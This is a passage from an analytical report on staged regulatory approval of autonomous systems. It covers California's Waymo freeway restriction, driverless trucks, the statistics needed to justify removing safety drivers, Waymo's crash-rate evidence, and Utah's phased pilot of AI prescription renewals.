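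Most accounts treat the May pause as Waymo's own decision, although CBS News reports that the DMV referred to a prior restriction. If the pause was voluntary, the DMV's rules did not require Waymo to prove that its repair worked before it returned. Waymo added Austin about six weeks after the return began, and its cars were again driving into a closed work zone just over three months after the return.

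The November order removed freeways from the operating domain. Waymo's cars continued to drive themselves on surface streets, where the company says it provides over half a million trips a week. It has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted two of Waymo's permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing. The permit for testing with a safety driver is not one of them, so Waymo can continue testing on California's freeways with safety drivers. The Los Angeles Times, however, wrote that Waymo can't test on those freeways, and Engadget suggested that tests with safety drivers might take place outside the state.

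Leaving that permit alone was sensible, because Waymo needs evidence from freeway driving to show that it has fixed the fault. Each time a specialist has to steer a car away from a closed lane, the company learns that the repair is incomplete. Construction workers still face some risk, since a specialist's attention can lapse.

The DMV acted even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries on US 101. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who proposed the "Level 2+" category, welcomed the order as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes him and Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor. Riggs said data show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often fail to understand context.

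Overall crash figures are weak evidence on whether the order was justified. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo has by far the largest fleet, and the Los Angeles Times found that its crash rate per million miles is falling. Even if the overall rate is good, cars that repeatedly enter work zones at freeway speed endanger the people working there.

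The order also costs Waymo money, which gives it a reason to fix the fault properly. Koopman gave the example of airport trips, which are much less attractive on surface streets.

The restriction has no end date. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that Waymo filed two safety recalls within days of the order. Under the new rules, the DMV can immediately suspend vehicles solely because their driving system is under an open federal recall. This could make companies reluctant to report defects, though the DMV can choose to spare those that report early. Later in November, the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* still described the freeway restriction as in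 force.

### Heavy trucks and the human in the cab

Until April 2026, California did not allow self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on its roads. The new rules open the three stages to them, with extra limits. Driverless trucks may not carry oversize loads or bulk liquids, and they have to stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the roads are on a direct route between depots or similar sites.

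The first heavy-truck permits went to Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of driverless trucks. A company must start with a permit to test with a safety driver, then complete 100,000 supervised miles in California before it can apply for the next permit. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have gone to court over the trucks. California Teamsters have also demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence, according to SlashGear.

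Labour groups have tried several times to have driverless trucks restricted or banned by law, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained human in every self-driving vehicle above 10,000 pounds. Under the bill, a company could not have removed the human no matter how many miles its trucks had driven safely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and wrote that existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate the trucks.

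Supporters of requiring a human driver can point to the damage a heavy truck does when it fails, and to errors that remote staff learn about too late. Drivers also do work besides steering. When a truck breaks down on the shoulder, federal rules require someone to put warning devices on the road behind it, and a driverless truck has nobody to do this. Land Line reports that federal regulators have allowed Level 4 trucks to use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, called this a relaxation of safety standards that should alarm everyone on the highway.

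Companies object that the requirement would remove much of the benefit. Industry representatives say driverless trucks could run nearly 24 hours a day because they need no rest breaks, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). Federal rules generally allow truck drivers 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty, and California applies the working-hours rules to safety drivers in trucks, so a truck with one attendant would sit idle for about half the day. Aurora plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030, which would be impossible if every state required someone in the cab.

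The safety argument for a permanent attendant is weaker than it looks, because attention lapses on long highway trips. An attendant would still be useful after a breakdown and at inspections, but those tasks don't require someone in every cab for the whole trip, and roadside crews could do some of them. The unions' concern about jobs is legitimate, and a legislature can openly choose to protect jobs. If it wants to protect safety, it could require a human in the cab until a company meets stated conditions, and let the DMV restore the requirement if the trucks perform worse.

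### Britain's authorisations and the American federal proposal

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in order to intervene. The Act does not set a number of test miles. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. California's rules contain no such comparison.

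Each British authorisation lists the vehicle's automated features, where and when they may operate, and whether each one needs a user-in-charge. A motorway feature that returns control at the exit needs a user-in-charge, who may look away from the road but must respond to a transition demand. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey. Each authorisation also names a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

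A car with a safety driver who watches the road is not driving itself under the Act's definition, so such tests take place under ordinary traffic law. Authorisation therefore begins at about the point where California's driverless testing starts, which leaves the company to decide how much supervised testing is enough before applying. Level 3 is also not a practice stage for Level 4 under the Act. A feature that needs a user-in-charge is a different product from one that doesn't, and a carmaker could sell the motorway feature for decades without planning to remove the person.

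The British scheme has produced little evidence so far. In June 2025, the government said it would bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the main authorisation system was not due to be operating by late 2026. It also said that small taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver could start under a separate permit from spring 2026. Permits for the taxi-like services need the local licensing authority's consent, which gives British cities a veto that Los Angeles lacks.

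The United States has no national permit for driverless operation. In January 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme. Companies would enter at one of two steps, depending on whether their vehicles relied on "fallback personnel", people trained to supervise the system and take over. Independent assessors would examine each company's safety processes, and NHTSA would set terms for each participant. California's two testing permits are divided in the same way, but a company that disliked its AV STEP terms could have stayed out of the programme.

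NHTSA published the proposal five days before a change of administration and had not finalized it by the start of 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would limit states' power to regulate how automated driving systems perform. If such a law prevented restrictions like the one on Waymo, the main remaining tool would be the federal recall, and Waymo's June recall did not keep its cars out of closed lanes.

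### Who has to prove what, and how fast

California uses fixed numbers to decide when a company may apply, and judgement to decide whether to approve the application. The numbers are easy to check and the same for everyone. Judgement is necessary because 50,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and 50,000 miles in central San Francisco are not equally good evidence. But it means neither companies nor the public can predict the decision, particularly when the rules don't say how much risk is too much.

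California relies on judgement alone for demotion, and a numerical threshold would help. For example, the DMV could announce that a company will lose driverless freeway access after two incursions into closed freeway lanes within 30 days, until it proves that it has fixed the fault. Freedom Bunker reports that seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, so this rule would have restricted Waymo almost six months earlier, and the company would have needed the DMV's agreement to return. Companies would argue about what counts as an incursion, and some might search less carefully for their own errors. The DMV would therefore also need reports from road crews and the police, who can now send it notices of traffic violations by driverless cars.

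The burden of proof shifts when a vehicle reaches deployment. Until then, it lies with the company, and if the DMV does nothing, the vehicle stays at its current stage. Testing permits also expire after two years, so a company regularly has to make its case again. A deployment permit doesn't expire, so the vehicles keep driving unless the DMV acts, even if the traffic, software and fleet size have all changed since approval. A review every two years would put the burden back on the company without stopping the service.

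An emergency restriction immediately returns the burden of proof to the company. This is reasonable because a construction worker may die if the DMV wrongly leaves Waymo's cars on the freeways, whereas if it wrongly keeps them off for a month, passengers have slower trips and the company loses money.

The DMV's speed is harder to judge. The agency restricted Waymo five days after the incident on Interstate 280, while the company had waited 20 months between getting permission to use highways and offering its first paid freeway rides. But the order came 177 days after the incursions on 18 May, and the public learned of it six days later. California requires a public notice before it approves driverless deployment, but when it restricts a permit, the company has to notify only the owners of the affected vehicles. A robotaxi company generally runs its own fleet, so road crews and other drivers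 get no notice under that rule.

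## What evidence would justify removing the attendant

California requires 50,000 supervised miles before driverless testing. Those miles measure the car and the safety driver together, so they don't directly measure the risk the public faces from the car alone after the driver leaves.

Suppose a company's cars finish the 50,000 miles without a crash, but safety drivers took over five times when the car would otherwise have hit something. Without those drivers, the cars would have had five crashes, or 100 per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, put the human rate on surface streets in Waymo's cities at 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the cars alone would crash about 25 times as often as human drivers. With only five events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 233 per million miles, but even 32 is about eight times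 the human rate.

Crash rates from real test fleets also can't show how safe the software would be without a safety driver. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that automated cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers. The software may have driven as well as a human, or it may have driven much worse while the safety drivers prevented the additional crashes.

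### Replaying the takeovers

To estimate the risk of the car driving without an attendant, a company has to work out which takeovers prevented a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a method called counterfactual or "what if" simulation. The car records its own movements and those of everyone around it. After a takeover, engineers load the recording into a simulator, start at the moment the human intervened, and let the software keep driving. If the simulated car's position overlaps with that of another road user, they count a potential collision.

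The main difficulty is that other people would have reacted to the software's driving. In one of Waymo's examples, the software would have slowed sharply for a pedestrian, but the real car did not because its operator had taken over. The recorded path of the vehicle behind therefore doesn't show its driver braking in response, as they probably would have. Engineers can add simulated drivers who react, but if these are more alert than real ones, the simulator will miss crashes that would have happened.

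The software version used in a replay also affects how useful the results are. Waymo could have replayed its 2019 takeovers with its newest software, but its researchers considered this potentially misleading because engineers had already used those takeovers to improve the software. A good result would show that the company had fixed the known problems but give little information about new ones.

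Replay also begins with a takeover, so it misses errors that the safety driver did not notice. If a car enters a closed lane at night when no crew is working there, and the driver doesn't react, there is nothing to replay. A company can partly make up for this by having people review a random sample of ordinary driving.

A single replay figure is therefore too precise. If a company replays 200 takeovers and finds five crashes, but the simulator missed another five, the true rate is double the reported one. Reporting two counts would be better, one assuming that other road users react well and one assuming that they don't react at all.

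### How little a clean record proves

Now suppose that a car has driven *n* miles with nobody on board to help, and has not crashed. If crashes occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of getting through *n* miles without one is

**e^(−rn)**

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance to 5%. Then *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

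**r ≈ 3/n**

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would be less than 1 in 20. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit. It is the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

For 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper limit is 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. For 500,000 miles without a crash, the distance California requires for heavy trucks, it is 6 per million, about one and a half times the human rate for all vehicles. The same arithmetic applies outside driving. Utah's pilot for prescription renewals uses a threshold of 250 reviews, and 250 renewals without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%.

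More serious events are rarer, so it takes more miles to rule out a rate worse than the human one.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 | 740,000 |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first two human rates come from Teoh and colleagues, and the third comes from Waymo. These three cover surface streets. The last, from *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is the US average for all roads.

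The 275 million mile figure became well known in 2016 through *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), also from RAND, points out that, as a result, it may be impossible to measure the safety of these cars accurately until very many of them are on the road.

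A zero-crash test also fails many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car as safe as a human has a 5% chance of driving 740,000 miles without a crash. A car with half the human crash rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. A fairer test runs longer and allows a few crashes. After one crash, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the car needs roughly 1.2 million miles instead of 740,000. The company has to fix the length of the test in advance, because otherwise it could keep driving until the record looks good.

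### Using what the company already knows

The 3/*n* limit is calculated from road miles alone, so it leaves out the company's earlier evidence from design reviews, simulations and track tests. Bayesian inference can combine that evidence with the road miles, but an assessor who starts with overly optimistic assumptions can conclude that the car is safe even when the road miles barely support it.

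Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the crash rate is below some target. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later paper on the method, finds that substantially less road testing is needed if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety beforehand. Otherwise, the company must still rely largely on the number of miles driven.

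The 90% confidence figure is the weak point, since a design review can't establish it. A regulator could check it against the company's past predictions. If the company was 90% confident that each of its last ten releases had no serious defect, and four of them had one, its confidence estimates are much less reliable than it claims.

### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

Aviation has a similar problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while tests before certification might amount to about a thousand. A test programme that short cannot show that an aircraft type will fly safely for its whole life. But the certifier initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when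 more aircraft will be flying.

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini expressed this idea mathematically for self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises their method, "confidence bootstrapping", as tying each stage of deployment to a conservative lower limit on the chance of operating without failure for a set future period.

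A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the assessor's initial confidence that the software does not have a certain dangerous fault. If it does have the fault, it fails with some unknown probability *q* on each mile. After *r* miles without a failure, the chance of driving another *n* miles without one is

**[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]**

The conservative choice is the value of *q* that makes this chance as small as possible. A fault with a tiny *q* hardly matters over the next *n* miles, and one with a large *q* would almost certainly have appeared already. The worst case is a value in between, where the fault is rare enough to have gone unseen so far but common enough to appear soon.

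| Miles in the next stage | Starting confidence 50% | Starting confidence 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of all miles so far | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| As many as all miles so far | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times all miles so far | 59.6% | 92.7% |

Each percentage is the guaranteed minimum chance that the next stage passes without the failure. It depends on the factor by which the fleet's total mileage grows, not on how many miles the fleet has already driven. If a company starts with 90% confidence and at most doubles its total mileage at each stage, the minimum stays at 97.4%. If it multiplies its total mileage by eleven, the minimum is 92.7%, almost as low as before the first mile.

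Waymo's early growth was closer to the bottom row. According to the mileage figures in Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023, about ten times its total for all earlier years, and about 40 million in 2024, four times its total through 2023. The crash record from those years turned out well, but the driverless miles Waymo had completed by the start of 2023 could not have guaranteed that.

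### When the software or the roads change

All these calculations assume that the car and its use stay the same. Jones (2025) quotes Strigini in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange about the RAND report, where Strigini names the environment and the pattern of driving among the things that must not vary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter about software, accepting test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same version.

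Taken literally, that would reset the count to zero with every update, so a company that updates its software every month could never gather enough evidence. It would also discard useful evidence, since most updates don't change most of the car's behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to carry some of the evidence over to the updated software.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through the example of a car that moves from one operating domain to another. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the system and is 90% sure that the new domain is no harder for it than the old one. The car then completes 200 test scenarios in the new domain without a failure. With no experience from the old domain, confidence rises to 84.4%. With 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain as well, it rises to about 89.9%, and more of them add almost nothing.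 Driving in the suburbs can therefore support a move downtown up to a point, after which the company needs evidence from driving downtown. The result also depends on the assessor being 90% sure that the new domain is no harder, which is in doubt when a company moves from city streets to freeways.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has the best evidence of any company on how a car performs without an attendant. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed study of its crash rates and covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers of the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. Intersection crashes between vehicles that caused an injury were 96% less frequent for Waymo's cars (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%),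 and those in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

Waymo did the study itself and has since updated the figures on its website using the same general method. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
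| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The top row corresponds to about three crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the reduction could plausibly be anything from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, provide an outside check. They have submitted their study to a journal. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts to federal regulators, while people often don't tell the police about real crashes. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered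 yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%).

The two groups used different methods, and both found far fewer crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

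The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction and depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. The IIHS researchers make neither adjustment, and their San Francisco data include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they contribute to the figure of "90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco". In the IIHS data, the reduction is about 76% for injury crashes and only 35% for all police-reportable crashes.

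Another criticism is that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they deploy have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. The time of day could also bias the comparison, in either direction. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, another Waymo study, finds that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., but the website's benchmark can't adjust for this.

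Another objection is that the average human is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this point in its title. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The average driver is the right comparison if a robotaxi replaces a random car trip, but a regulator deciding whether a company has done enough could fairly ask for more, as Britain does with its standard of a careful and competent driver.

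The evidence on fatal crashes is still inconclusive. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND report, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. *Data*, a Tucson news report on the Phoenix figures, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the death still counts because human crash statistics also include drivers who were not at fault. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a separate result on fatalities.

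No comparable evidence exists for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

### What an average can hide

Waymo's website covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The closed-lane fault that led the DMV to bar its cars from California's freeways therefore does not affect the figures above. Even a record that included freeways might not have revealed the fault, because a car can drive into a closed lane and out again without crashing. The Tucson report notes that when Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 over construction sites, federal data contained no Phoenix incident related to freeway construction.

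Suppose one in every 10,000 miles a fleet drives is past a lane closure, and its cars have 100 injury crashes per million of those miles, about 25 times the human benchmark for ordinary streets. The closures would raise the fleet's overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. In ten million miles, the fleet would have an average of 0.1 injury crashes at closures, so it would most likely have none.

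The obvious remedy is to divide the record by place, road and situation, but each part then contains less evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars have had no crash with a serious injury, which its website presents as a reduction of 100%. They have driven 8.6 million miles there, so the 3/*n* limit on the rate of such crashes is 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there.

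Small numbers of crashes can also cause false alarms. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later and larger record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

Shares of crashes can also mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash shrinks as a share of the total only if its rate falls by more than the overall rate. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes because other types fell even further, though Waymo's cars still have 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the benchmark. In most of the two-vehicle rear-end collisions that Teoh and colleagues examined, the other driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

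### Building a safety case

At the end of 2022, Waymo had driven fewer than a million driverless miles, too few to show much about injuries. It could not have used its present record to decide whether to remove its safety drivers. It says it doesn't use the record to approve new software either, and relies instead on a safety case.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car does not enter closed lanes". The company breaks this into smaller claims that each need their own evidence: the car detects cones and signs, it treats a closed lane as closed, and it has somewhere safe to go if it notices the closure too late. This structure exposes gaps. A company that had only tested whether its cars detect cones would have good evidence for the first smaller claim but none for the second, which is where Waymo's closed-lane fault may have been.

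UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. Philip Koopman led the work on it. The standard lists hazards and topics that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but the public can't judge how safe a car is from its conformance to the standard.

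A company may write the case to justify a decision it has already made. An independent assessor should therefore be free to look for evidence against each claim, and should see failed tests as well as successful ones.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds after release. For the claim about closed lanes, the indicator could be how many times cars enter a closed lane per thousand closures they encounter. This is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Other candidates are close passes to pedestrians, hard braking, and driving outside the approved domain. A useful indicator has to track events that are common enough to measure within weeks and closely connected to real harm. Hard braking is common enough but can be misleading, since braking hard to avoid a child is the right thing to do.

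### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, people compared self-driving companies by counting disengagements, the times when a safety driver took over or the system handed back control. The count is tempting because every test fleet can produce it and it usually falls as the software improves.

The number of times a driver takes over depends on the driver's instructions as well as the car. Suppose one company tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, which they do 50 times in 10,000 miles. Another tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to wait, and they take over twice in the same distance. The second company appears 25 times better, although it has easier roads and exposes the people on them to more risk. If regulators reward low counts, companies have a reason to make their drivers wait longer.

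*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) studied what happened before and during crashes involving test cars. Human operators often took over when the car's behavior made them uncomfortable. In those crashes, 44% of the automated car's slowdowns led to a takeover, and 68% of takeovers were the last action before the collision. The sample includes only crashes, so it can't show how often takeovers succeed, but it does show that a single count of takeovers combines early precautions with last-moment reactions.

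Disengagement numbers are still useful inside a company. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements to follow the trend as the software changed, and suggested using the models to plan further testing. A falling trend on the same roads, with the same instructions to drivers, is a reasonable sign of progress. To decide whether to move the system to the next stage, the company needs to know what would have happened without the takeover, which requires replay.

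### A promotion file

A company could put its evidence for removing the attendant into one document and agree on the conditions with the regulator before the tests begin. For example, a robotaxi company might want to start Level 4 operation without safety drivers. Its cars would drive on city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, inside a mapped area of 20 square miles, except in heavy rain. The company has remote assistants but no remote drivers.

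| Claim | Test | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without its driver, the car crashes less often than humans do | Two million miles with safety drivers on one software version, and replay of every takeover | At most three crashes, counting real and replayed ones |
| The car reaches a safe state without help | 300 staged failures on a closed track, such as a dead sensor, a burst tyre or a lost connection | No failure to stop outside active lanes where the road allows it |
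| The car handles rare hazards | 600 staged encounters for each hazard on a list that includes closed lanes, school buses and emergency scenes | No dangerous error |
| Remote staff can cope with a surge | An unannounced drill with ten times the usual requests | No car blocks a lane for more than two minutes |

The limit of three crashes comes from the same statistics as the 3/*n* rule. With three crashes in two million miles, the 95% upper limit is 3.9 per million, just below the human rate of 4.06, and with four it is 4.6. An outside team does the replay, and if the simulated outcome depends on how other people react, the takeover counts as a crash. A car with half the human crash rate would fail this test more often than not. The test also requires a large fleet. Two hundred cars that each drive 150 miles a day need about 67 days to cover two million miles, while a start-up with ten cars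 would need more than three years. A small company might have to accept a smaller first stage in return for being allowed to provide weaker evidence.

Even if the system has no failures in 300 track tests, its true failure rate could still be 1%, and with none in 600 it could be 0.5%. If the fleet meets 1,000 closed lanes a month, a 0.5% rate would mean five dangerous errors a month. So the first driverless stage has to be small, and the company has to count those errors as they occur.

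The company starts with ten cars and 100,000 driverless miles. If that goes well, it may drive another 100,000, then 200,000, then 400,000, so that no later stage covers more miles than all the earlier stages combined.

The file also contains a stopping rule that returns safety drivers to every car if the fleet has three police-reportable crashes in its first 100,000 miles. A car as safe as a human would trigger this rule less than once in 100 times, while a car with ten times the human crash rate would trigger it about 77% of the time. The drivers also return after a single serious injury that the car helped to cause, entry into a closed lane, or illegal pass of a stopped school bus. The company can't restart the count after a bad week or reclassify a crash without the assessor's agreement.

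Finally, the file states which evidence the company loses when it changes something.

| Change | What the company must repeat |
| --- | --- |
| A new tool for remote staff | The surge drill |
| New brakes or sensors | The track tests and the replay |
| A new version of the driving software | The replay and the staged hazards, then 200,000 miles with safety drivers |
| A new type of road | Every test |

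Even with no crashes in the 200,000 miles after a software update, the upper limit would be 15 crashes per million miles, so those miles would reveal only an update that makes the car much worse. The company is relying on its earlier miles for the rest of the evidence, and it has to explain why the new version should be at least as safe as the old one. It should also install the update in one driverless car in ten before the others. If the update repairs a dangerous fault, waiting is also risky. In that case the company can keep its driverless cars off the roads where the fault occurs and test the repair there with safety drivers.

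## AI prescription renewals in Utah, stage by stage

Utah is trying staged release in medicine. Doctronic, a New York company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, has an AI system that renews prescriptions. At first, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the next stage, the doctor checks renewals after they reach the pharmacy, and eventually checks only a sample of them.

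Utah negotiates with one company at a time, whereas California wrote general rules for all companies. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive specific state rules if the agency that licenses the profession agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic, which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months. Doctronic's renewal service began in December and costs patients $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

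### What the system may renew

The system may extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including vitamin E, the antidepressant sertraline and the blood thinner apixaban. It excludes controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug that calls for laboratory tests. The memo notes that doctors use a kidney test to judge whether metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, is still appropriate, and it proposes laboratory checks for two other listed drugs, apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

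### From request to pharmacy

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. It also asks about allergies and other medicines. The system approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines. It refers the case to a doctor if the answers don't fit them, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send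 it to a Doctronic doctor.

These triggers work only if the patient knows about the problem and mentions it. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel fine and answer every question honestly. Surescripts won't reveal the problem either, because it records which drugs a patient received but not laboratory results or doctors' notes, so the AI could make an error without issuing a takeover request.

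The memo acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers, but argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queued requests with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit, but let them refuse both. Requiring one or the other would shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These are good reasons not to impose a strict requirement, but the memo compares the AI with weaker examples of ordinary practice.

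The agreement also gives little help to patients whom the system turns away. If the system can't match a patient to the bottle, it offers an e-mail address for technical support, and the patient may run out of the drug. Utah already has something close to a safe state, since a pharmacist may dispense an emergency supply of a non-controlled drug, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorization. The system could tell every patient it turns away about this option.

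### Three phases of review

| Phase | What doctors do | Length in the signed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Review every renewal after it has gone out | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | Review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | No fixed length |

The largest change comes between phases 1 and 2. In phase 1, a doctor can stop a bad renewal. In phase 2, the patient may have been taking the drug for days before a doctor looks at the case, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of only 10% of cases, but the agreement and the state's later letter to the medical board both describe a review of every case.

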